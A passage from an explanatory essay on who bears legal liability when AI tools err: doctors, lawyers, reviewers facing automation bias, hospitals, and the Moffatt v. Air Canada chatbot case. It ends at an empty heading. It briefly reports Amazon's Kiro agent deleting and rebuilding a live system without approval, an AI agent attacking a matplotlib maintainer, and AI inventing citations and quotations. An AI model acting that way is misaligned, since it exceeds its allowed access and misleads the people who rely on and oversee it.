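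A doctor who reasonably relied on an AI tool's wrong result has not been negligent, so the patient's claim against that doctor fails. Clyde & Co suggests that the patient may have to pursue the company that developed or supplied the tool, although the British law that makes manufacturers pay without proof of fault does not clearly cover pure software. Stronger evidence for a tool makes it harder to sue a doctor for trusting it, so better software could harm fewer patients but leave those it does harm with a weaker claim against the doctor.

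### How mock jurors judge doctors

Price and colleagues reasoned from legal principles, but in America a jury may decide whether a doctor acted reasonably. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how jurors might decide by giving 2,000 American adults a short description of a case. Participants judged doctors who had given standard care more favourably, and also those who had accepted the AI's advice.

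Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and extended it to Germany. Each participant read one of four versions of a scenario about a cancer patient whose doctor had consulted the hospital's usual AI system before choosing a chemotherapy dose. In every version, the dose harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

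| Dose the software recommended | Doctor's decision | Average rating, 1,202 American adults | Average rating, 1,358 German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Reject | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard | Accept | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Reject | 5.03 | 4.94 |

If jurors cared only about custom, a doctor who rejected a nonstandard dose would have scored well above one who accepted it. Among the Americans, the doctor who rejected it scored slightly lower, and the 95% confidence interval puts any advantage from rejecting it at 0.14 points at most. This is good evidence that ordinary people do not apply the rule that worried Price and colleagues. Doctors who rejected a standard recommendation scored lowest in both countries, presumably because they had gone against both custom and the software.

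Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German doctors, because German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert whose opinion often decides the case. The doctors were more lenient than the public but showed a similar pattern. Accepting a standard recommendation scored 6.03 and rejecting it 5.31, while the scores for accepting and rejecting a nonstandard recommendation did not differ significantly.

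The experiment has several limits. Nearly half the Americans who took part did not finish or failed attention checks, and the doctors all came from four university hospitals. Participants did not hear opposing experts or deliberate with other jurors. An American judge can also end a case before it reaches a jury if the patient has no expert to testify that the doctor breached the standard of care. That expert may give more weight to customary practice than a juror would.

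Radiologists face a different risk when they dismiss something their software flagged. Michael Bernstein, Brian Sheppard and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), they were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if the AI had flagged the abnormality. Bernstein suggested that people may think AI is more accurate than it is. Jurors who learned the software's error rates were less likely to side with the patient.

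Berz gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 9% of healthy women, in a group where 1% have cancer. Among 10,000 women, it would flag 90 of the 100 who have cancer and 891 of the 9,900 who do not. About 91% of the flags would be false alarms, so a radiologist who dismissed one would usually be right. But a jury hears only about a flag that turned out to be correct, and without the error rates the radiologist's decision looks much worse.

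The order in which a radiologist works may also matter. AJMC describes a later experiment in *Nature Health* in which jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read a scan alone and then again with the AI's result. Together, the radiology experiments suggest that the law could lead some doctors to follow the software instead of customary practice. A radiologist who fears a jury has a reason to order another test whenever the software flags a scan, even if the flag is probably wrong.

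### The UK's legal statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) tried to reduce the uncertainty without waiting for cases by publishing its *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which covers accidental harm under the private law of England and Wales. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* describes the taskforce as an industry-led initiative that promotes the use of English law for technology. Specialist barristers wrote the statement after a public consultation, with advice from an expert group that included Whittaker.

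The statement does not bind any court. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes the taskforce's disclaimer that it is not giving legal advice, but still expects the statement to influence judges. That seems likely, since Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI* reports that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier work on cryptoassets.

The taskforce mainly concludes that existing law can deal with most harm from AI and needs no special regime. Its role in promoting English law may have favoured that conclusion, but its reasoning about professionals is conventional. It treats AI as a tool, which cannot itself be liable because it is not a legal person. Professionals must use it with the same reasonable care and skill as any other tool. Courts will decide what that standard requires for each profession and task, with help from expert witnesses and professional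 guidance.

The taskforce's examples of how a professional could fall short include using a new system for client work without investigating it or checking that anyone has tested it for the task, and putting a client's confidential information into an insecure system. Professionals should be able to explain, at least broadly, how the AI they use works. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports another of the taskforce's examples, in which a lawyer has AI assess a claim's chances of success without telling the client. This is probably a breach of duty, but telling the client would not excuse careless use.

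The clearest example in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* (Hughes-Williams and Brain, 2026) is a barrister who uses AI to write submissions and leaves invented authorities in them. The taskforce considers this a breach of the barrister's duty of care and possibly contempt of court. English judges had already referred lawyers to their regulators for similar conduct. According to the statement, the same carelessness could also support a claim for compensation.

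Professional guidance will help courts decide such claims, but a professional who follows it could still be found liable. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell point out in *The evolving standard*, a commentary on the draft statement, that under Bolitho a judge can still find a whole profession's view illogical. For example, if a regulator told barristers to check only a sample of AI-generated citations, a judge could reasonably ask why they did not check them all.

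### When not using AI becomes negligent

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, gave a 2024 speech to negligence barristers titled *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*. The taskforce agrees that professionals could be negligent for not using AI. Mills & Reeve lists the taskforce's examples: a radiologist who does not use a highly effective and affordable system for finding tumours, an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud in a huge number of similar transactions, and a solicitor who does not advise a client to consider AI for reviewing a large volume of documents.

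The solicitor's duty is the easiest to accept because it requires only advice, which the client can reject. The radiologist's is harder to judge, but there is now good evidence about one such system. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI (full results in Gommers et al., *The Lancet*, January 2026). Radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% when two radiologists read each scan without it. False alarms did not increase. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the benefit to patients' health is less certain than the gain in detection.

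A hospital that still used two radiologists and no AI in 2026 could probably defend itself under Bolam, because many responsible specialists work that way. It could say it was waiting for national guidance or testing the software on its own patients. Berz notes that the NHS lists 29 compliance steps for adopting AI, 20 of them legally necessary, so a hospital can't adopt it immediately. Cost is a weaker excuse, since earlier results from the Swedish trial showed AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

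The defence will become harder to make once NICE recommends such software or most similar hospitals use it. That would largely meet Berz's conditions, and a hospital would need a specific reason not to have it. English courts have already used Bolitho to question doctors who did not use available tests. In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), the risk of serious harm was small, but the court found it illogical not to refer the patient to hospital.

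The taskforce's example puts the duty on the radiologist, although a radiologist employed by a hospital rarely chooses its software. If the hospital never bought the AI system, it is the more natural defendant. The radiologist is more exposed to liability if the hospital installed the system, requires staff to use it and can show that this radiologist ignored it. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell advise professionals who decide against AI to work out their reasons at the time rather than invent them after a complaint.

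Even then, the patient must prove that the software would more likely than not have made a difference. In 1,000 women with cancer, the Swedish figures imply that two radiologists without AI would find 738 of the cancers and miss 262, while AI-supported screening would find 805, or 67 more. If it also found every cancer the radiologists found, it would catch only 67 of the 262 they missed, or about 26%. These averages are therefore not enough to prove that AI would have revealed a particular patient's cancer.

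The patient's lawyers could run the old scan through the software that the hospital should have used. Mandagere reports that the taskforce expects experts to fill gaps in the evidence with such experiments. If the software clearly flagged the right place, that would help the patient's case considerably, though the hospital could reply that a radiologist might have dismissed the flag. The same test would be less reliable for a chatbot, which may answer the same question differently each time.

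### How few cases there are

In 2019 Price and colleagues found "essentially no case law" on liability for medical AI, and seven years later there is still very little. Vos wrote in the foreword to the UK statement that few cases about harm from AI had reached the courts. Tacconelli and colleagues cite the shortage of real negligence cases as a reason for using simulated ones. Neither they nor Berz discusses a decided case in which a patient sued a doctor for following or rejecting an AI system's advice.

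However, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, and the doctors' regulator has received referrals about misuse of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol for both points. The negligence claims may be decided on grounds other than AI.

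Delay probably explains some of the shortage, because patients can take years to discover an injury and bring a case. Settlements are often confidential, and a patient may never learn that the doctor used AI. Berz argues that patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their care, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may not record it in the notes.

Missing records can count against a defendant who had a duty to keep them. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had failed to measure noise levels as it should have, so the court gave the worker's evidence the benefit of the doubt. Mandagere reports that the taskforce suggests the same approach where a professional should have recorded a decision about whether an AI result was reliable. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), however, the court would not draw the conclusion the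 claimant wanted from a missing call log, because nobody had been obliged to preserve it.

Clients also appear to sue their lawyers over AI only rarely, even though courts have dealt with hundreds of lawyers who filed hallucinated material. Gatehouse Chambers' *The ghost in the machine* predicts that negligence claims will increasingly allege poor supervision of technology. Suits may be rare because many fake citations come to light before they affect the result, and some clients win anyway. The client may also share the blame, as Joanne Couvrette apparently did for the fake cases that cost her a $12 million claim.

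A client whose case was already weak may have lost very little. If a lawyer's fake citations cause a court to throw out a £100,000 claim that had a 30% chance of success, an English court can value the lost chance at about £30,000. In most American states, the client would have to prove that the claim would probably have succeeded, and so would recover nothing for losing it.

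## Whether a human signatory can catch the errors

Malpractice suits and court penalties keep a person answerable for work that software has done, but they reduce errors only if that person can find them. A signatory needs time to check, the skill to recognise a mistake, some information that does not come from the software, and the power to refuse to sign. Eric Cropp had the skill and authority to reject the infusion in Cleveland, but he had little time, and his information about the saline came from the technician and a misleading empty bag.

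People who review AI output often lack the knowledge, time, or power to reject it. In *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of programming contests, participants could not reliably judge AI output in fields they did not understand. Some preferred to review code in small pieces, but under time pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. Reviewers can also be formally allowed to refuse output but unable to do so in practice. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes workplaces where productivity targets discourage people from questioning the system, so they routinely accept its output.

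### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A pharmacist makes the first kind of error by approving a wrong dose because the software recommended it, and the second by overlooking a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared.

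*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results of the best-known experiment on doctors, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
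|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists had the mammogram in front of them, so they had independent information. But the experimenters made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors advice from ChatGPT-4o that they could choose whether to consult. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who got unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points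 lower on average.

Both experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the gap may come from losing useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that is more informative because it includes a baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

A reviewer with this bias may still do better with AI than without it. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining errors, or fewer than two per 100 scans.

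### The arithmetic of review

A document's length is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), the time depends on how novel the work is, what evidence is available, how expert the reviewer is and what could go wrong. Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, adds that checking requires the same scarce skills that organisations hoped AI would reduce their need for.

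Suppose an analyst takes 60 minutes to write a report. With AI, drafting takes 5 minutes, but checking the draft properly takes 45 of the 55 minutes saved, so the analyst can finish 9.6 reports in an eight-hour day instead of eight. An employer who bought the software to double or quadruple output will want more reports than that.

| Reports the employer expects each day | Minutes per report | Minutes left for checking | Share of a proper check |
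|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60 | 55 | All of it |
| 16 | 30 | 25 | 56% |
| 32 | 15 | 10 | 22% |

At 16 reports a day, the analyst must either miss the target or sign work that nobody has fully checked. The employer created that choice when it set the target, but only the analyst's name is on the report.

Some real workloads are like those at the bottom of the table. *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* (Waugh, 2026) describes a news site where one person was publishing more than 50 stories a day. Over eight hours, that leaves less than ten minutes to write and check each story. Checking ten facts at a minute each would take longer than that.

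The time saved in medicine has often been too short to allow much extra checking. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with a language model took 519 seconds per case and doctors without one took 565, a difference that was not statistically significant. The doctors' own checking is already counted in the 519 seconds, so one more minute per case would have eliminated the saving. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, but doctors who used it scored only two points higher. They evidently failed to use much of its correct advice, so a human check can lose right answers as well as catch wrong ones. Current models are much stronger, so this loss could be larger.

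*From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that lawyers usually have no measurements of where their software tends to fail, so they can't save time by checking only those parts and must either verify everything or accept a serious risk. Some courts require lawyers to certify that they reviewed AI output, but the certificate shows only that a review took place, and nobody knows how many errors such reviews miss.

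### When signing unread makes sense

A signatory with enough time may still decide that a check is not worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model this choice. Let *P*<sub>AI</sub> be the chance that the AI's answer is right and *P*<sub>H</sub> the chance that the person would be right after working on the problem. Working on it costs the person an effort *λ*. A correct result earns them *γ*, and a wrong one costs them *β*. A person who cares only about these payoffs accepts the AI's answer when

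*P*<sub>AI</sub> ≥ *P*<sub>H</sub> − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*).

The last term is positive whenever people would rather avoid effort, so they will sometimes accept the AI's answer even when they know they could do better.

In the earlier example of the $100 check, an error cost the worker $8,500 on average in damages and lost employment. With no reward for a correct result, the last term is 100/8,500, or about 0.012, so the worker checks only if checking raises the chance of a correct result by more than 1.2 percentage points. Since an error costs $20,000 in all, the check is worth making if it raises that chance by at least half a point. Suppose the software is right 99% of the time and a check would catch every error. The check would save $200 on average, but only $85 of that would go to the signatory, who would sign without checking because the check costs $100. Better software therefore weakens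 the incentive to check unless the penalty for each error rises.

Real signatories also have professional pride, and the model leaves that out. Researchers can test its main prediction, that people check more when the penalty for errors is heavier.

### Whether accountability improves the review

The decisive test is to compare reviewers who must answer for an error with reviewers who need not. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, come closest to doing this with practising doctors. They randomly assigned licensed physicians to four groups and analysed 96 of them, 24 per group. Each doctor diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasoning and could revise their own diagnosis if it differed.

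| What the doctors were told about responsibility | Final diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59.2% |
| The doctor bears all of it | 59.6% |
| The doctor and the AI's developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| It depends on the case, with reminders when doctor and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy. The groups were small, though, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.9 points to a gain of 9.8, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. The drop under shared responsibility narrowly missed statistical significance. The reminders clearly improved accuracy, but they could not help when the doctor and ChatGPT made the same mistake, because the doctor went straight to the next case whenever their answers matched. Liu and Wu report accuracy over all the cases rather than only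 those ChatGPT got wrong, so the improvement may partly come from doctors accepting good advice more readily.

These doctors read a statement about responsibility, but none of them faced a real penalty, as they could in a lawsuit or a board hearing.

In older experiments with automated aids, accountability had mixed effects on performance. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did better, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task. Students with a less reliable aid made more errors, except when the researchers had made them accountable. Wilkins cites another study,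 from 2000, in which accountability improved performance. BrainFacts reports that in a more recent hiring experiment, stressing users' responsibility for the decision did not help, but showing them several ratings of each candidate instead of one overall score did.

Experiments with real payments give a firmer test because participants can gain or lose money. *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024) varied how medical students earned their pay in a prescribing task. AI assistance cut overtreatment by up to 62%, and the largest reduction came when overtreatment cost the students money. So a penalty can change how people use AI, though this one was for overtreating, not for failing to check the AI's advice.

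Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half could win a bonus for accuracy. The bonus had no effect, but it was only £0.75 and only the most accurate 10% would get it.

Holstein and colleagues paid 180 people to identify distorted images with AI advice. One group earned 6p for each correct answer, while another earned 3p plus a 3p bonus for solving the problem themselves. The bonus cut the share of AI answers that people accepted outright from 51% to 13%, but accuracy fell slightly. People clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer in 45% of cases with the bonus and 17% without it. An employer who rewards staff for opening a document, or for ticking a box to say they have read it, could get the same result.

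A third group could earn a 6p bonus only on images where the AI had low confidence. On images where people normally did better than the AI, this group got 57.3% right, compared with 49.9% without a bonus. These participants also got through fewer images. The method depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy.

None of these experiments put anyone's job or licence at risk, so they don't rule out a larger effect from real sanctions. Washington's teachers improved only once they had reason to believe the threat of dismissal. But the teachers could respond by improving their own lessons, whereas a signatory has to find mistakes in someone else's work, and the threat of a sanction doesn't give them the time or knowledge they lack.

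### Skill and its loss

Reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required understanding the reporting rules, they caught only 31%, even though they had read a tutorial and the rules were on the screen.

Professionals start with much more knowledge than these participants, but they may lose some of it once software does the routine work. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. After they began using it, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI.

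That is a fall of about a fifth, but the study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of it. Other researchers have challenged the causal interpretation, and the journal has published a correction. The figures give hospitals a reason to measure unaided performance, but the size of any loss of skill due to AI remains uncertain.

Bauer also models how much work people must do themselves to keep their skill. The required share of cases is

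*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*),

where *π* is how often the AI fails, *φ* is how much a person learns from a failure and *γ* now stands for how fast skill fades. With Bauer's assumed values, people would need to work through 75% of cases in software development, where the AI fails on 30%, and 92% in radiology, where it fails on 10%. More reliable software therefore requires more human practice.

The result depends on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. A radiologist can also learn from an ordinary scan whose diagnosis later tests confirm, and a hospital can set practice cases with known answers. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. A hospital could similarly plant errors in AI output if it removed them before they reached a patient.

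### Workers who take the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. An analyst who must sign 32 reports a day is in this position.

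Some people who take the blame for an AI error could have caught it. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* published a summer reading list in which 10 of the 15 books did not exist. The freelance writer admitted that he had used AI and had not checked the result, and the syndicate that supplied the list stopped working with him. He could have found the errors in minutes by searching for each title. The newspaper could have done the same, but its newsroom did not review the supplement.

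Reporters can also catch invented quotations by checking the source. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article about the AI agent that had attacked a matplotlib maintainer, because the article attributed invented quotations to him. The reporter publicly accepted the blame and said he had been ill while using AI tools to extract quotations from the maintainer's blog. Comparing the quotations with the blog would have shown that they were invented.

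More reviewers do not necessarily help if none of them checks the text against its sources. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) reports that 26 faulty quotations in Rosenbaum's book survived five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. An editor can improve a sentence many times without looking up the quotation in it. Rosenbaum could have traced each quotation before publication, so the errors were avoidable, but the publisher's process gave false reassurance.

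Software engineers may have less chance to intervene. In December 2025, an incident involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, interrupted one of the company's cloud services. According to press reports, the agent had deleted and rebuilt the system it was working on without needing a second approval. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically overly broad access settings. The engineer could perhaps have restricted the agent's access beforehand, but careful reading would not have helped once it was acting on its own.

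Even when an engineer can approve each change, the approval may be little evidence that the engineer checked it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that reading every changed line, running the tests and comparing the result with the task takes far more effort than clicking "approve". Afterwards, the records look much the same either way. An employer deciding whether a worker deserves dismissal therefore also has to look at the workload and the tools.

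### The case for well-designed review

Defenders of human review can fairly object that many experiments used people with no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the studies that found bias used online workers judging unfamiliar matters, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and three others with experts on realistic tasks found only weak evidence. Dratsch's radiologists are an exception to this pattern among experts.

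Doctors at work don't appear to copy AI output wholesale either. In a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians started from the AI's draft in 58% of 919 replies, and kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found that the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment could not be reliably distinguished from the notes of those who had not. Neither study planted errors, so the results do not show how many the doctors would catch.

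Speech-recognition software provides direct evidence that review can work. *For the record*, a review of medical note-taking tools, reports that clinicians' checks reduced clinically significant errors in notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who was in the room remembers what the patient said, which provides the independent information a reviewer needs. Omissions are still hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. In simulations, editing an AI-generated note took 4.5 minutes on average, so clinics have to allow time for it.

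Several design choices make errors easier to catch. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide before seeing the AI's recommendation. This gives the reviewer an independent opinion but duplicates much of the work, so it suits a few high-risk decisions better than a long queue of routine ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Explanations are less dependable, because a fluent one can make a wrong answer more convincing. They help mainly when checking them is easier for the reader than solving the problem alone.

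Legal work shows why checks need to take less effort. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking AI-generated briefs because the penalties outweigh the effort of checking. That may be true of many lawyers, but the argument is based on the existence of penalties and court rules, not on data about how often lawyers check. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) finds that hallucinated citations in court filings are still increasing and recommends automated checks. Its AI checker also found citation errors in briefs that lawyers had filed before language models existed. If software confirms that the cited cases exist, lawyers can spend the time saved reading what those cases decided, although the reading takes far longer.

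## When an organisation deploys AI in place of employees

In Cleveland, Emily Jerry's family could point to the carelessness of the pharmacist, Eric Cropp, for which the law makes his employer pay. If a hospital lets software release infusions without a pharmacist and a child gets the wrong dose, the family has to find a person or an organisation that was careless, because software cannot be careless in the legal sense.

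### Why vicarious liability stalls

A court decides in three steps whether an employer is vicariously liable:

1. Somebody wronged the claimant, for example through negligence.
2. That person was the defendant's employee, or worked in a similar relationship.
3. The wrong was closely enough connected with the job.

The third step is seldom a serious obstacle in America, where a company can be liable even for the acts of an employee who disobeyed its orders (Diamantis, 2021, *Algorithms Acting Badly*).

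The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reasons in a non-binding statement that an AI system's owner cannot be vicariously liable for the system's errors. Vicarious liability makes one legal person answer for a wrong committed by another, and an AI system is not a legal person. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) adds that an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI. If a pharmacist carelessly approves the software's result, the family therefore has a claim against the hospital. The family would not have that claim if the hospital had removed the pharmacist from the process.

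American courts could try to get round the problem by looking for a careless programmer. Diamantis gives several reasons why this often fails. The programmers may work for another company, or the software may be the work of a large team in which no one member did enough to cause the harm. Software that learns from examples can also do damage even when everyone involved did their job properly.

Diamantis describes the case of Wanda Holbrook. An assembly robot bypassed safety protocols and killed her at a car-parts plant in 2015. Her husband sued five robotics companies. He had to identify an earlier negligent act that led indirectly to her death, rather than simply argue that one of the companies had killed her. In 2019 the judge ruled for one of the companies without a trial.

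### Duties that cannot be delegated

English law partly closes the accountability gap for hospitals and a few other organisations, which owe some duties that they cannot pass to anyone else, however carefully they choose a contractor. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) traces the modern rule to *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a pupil suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson that the council had outsourced. If an organisation owes such a duty and hands an essential part of the work to a contractor, the organisation is liable when the contractor's negligence hurts the person owed the duty.

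The taskforce applies this rule to an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it agreed to provide. It can pay the patient and then ask the developer for a contribution. According to Mandagere, employers also owe their staff a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work.

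The rule does not clearly cover cases where everybody was careful. Mishcon de Reya reads the statement to mean that the hospital would probably be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used. But *Woodland* still requires the contractor to have been negligent. If judges keep that requirement, the family must prove that the developer was careless, which may be harder than proving that the hospital was. If judges drop it for software, hospitals will in effect be liable without fault. The taskforce's example doesn't settle the point, because the defect in it is the developer's fault.

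Such duties are rare, and a bank or an airline seldom owes one to a customer who asks a question.

### Proving that the organisation was careless

Without a careless employee or a non-delegable duty, the claimant has to show that the organisation itself was negligent. Mandagere reports that a court would often look at which AI the organisation deployed, how it chose and tested the system, and whether using AI at all was reasonable. Ayres and Balkin (2024) also want the law to cover an organisation's decision to use AI in the first place. For the hospital's infusion software, the evidence might look like this:

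| Decision | Evidence that would help the family |
|---|---|
| Choosing the software | The hospital never asked whether anyone had tested it on concentrated saline |
| Testing it | A trial run passed two wrong bags, and the hospital went ahead anyway |
| Supervising it | Nurses reported near misses, and no manager paused the system |
| Using AI at all | A cheap barcode check would have been safer |

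The hospital and the developer hold most of this evidence in their files. The family's lawyers could question Cropp about what he did on one afternoon, but with an AI system they would have to reconstruct months of purchasing and testing, probably with a paid expert.

Claimants may also find that nobody acted unreasonably. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure very hard to predict. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's more encouraging view that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, unless the harm came from acts of a kind that nobody could have foreseen.

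Whether the error counts as unforeseeable then depends largely on how the court describes the act. If the court describes it broadly, as software passing a wrong bag, the hospital has trouble calling it unforeseeable, because any hospital could foresee that this would sometimes happen. The hospital has a fair chance if the description is narrower, such as software misreading a new supplier's label in a particular typeface, which perhaps no hospital could foresee. Even under the broad description, the family must prove that a careful hospital would have done something different.

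If they can't, they bear the loss themselves. CMS's *UKJT consultation* describes this as the usual position in English law when nobody was negligent and nobody promised a particular result.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision against an organisation that deployed AI concerned a few hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the page it linked to ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied within a week and received no refund.

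In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers used the phrase "separate legal entity" to describe what Air Canada's argument about its chatbot amounted to, though people often attribute the phrase to the airline. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives". That argument would have covered its human staff as well. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website.

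The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal found that Air Canada itself had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it did not need to rely on vicarious liability. Moffatt proved this failure with little more than a screenshot and the web page that contradicted it. The airline gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and it had already admitted by email that the chatbot's words were misleading.

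A better-prepared airline might have produced test results showing that its chatbot was right 99.9% of the time, then argued that it had taken reasonable care despite one wrong answer. Rivers did not have to decide whether that argument would succeed, and a small-claims tribunal's decision would not bind other courts anyway. Slaughter and May reports that the UK taskforce would also hold many businesses responsible for what their website chatbots say. But it would judge negligence by looking for careless decisions in design, testing and deployment, so good testing could still defeat a customer's claim.

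Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason for a customer to check one page of a company's website against another. An English court could reduce the damages of someone who knowingly followed an AI's bad advice. Mishcon de Reya gives the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is dangerous and that another would avoid the hazard.

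### California's ban on one defence

Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Baker Botts gives the law's starting date as 1 January 2026.

The ban is narrow, so a defendant can still raise any other defence, including evidence about what caused the harm and whether anyone could have foreseen it, and argue that another person or company was partly at fault. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had opposed an earlier draft because they feared it would keep such evidence out of court. The Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain, according to a California Legislature bill analysis (2025).

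The banned argument was not doing much harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had used it successfully, and cited *Moffatt* as a failed attempt. The committee also stressed that claimants must still prove every element of their case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported AB 316, acknowledged that the bill did not make this easier.

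If the infusion case arose in California, the hospital could not argue that the software acted alone, but it could still argue that it had tested the software properly and had no reason to expect this failure. The new law removes one defence, but it does not supply the careless person that vicarious liability requires. The law is in its first year, and no court appears to have published a decision applying it. Early disputes will probably be about how to distinguish the banned argument from a permitted one about foreseeability.

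### Treating software as an employee

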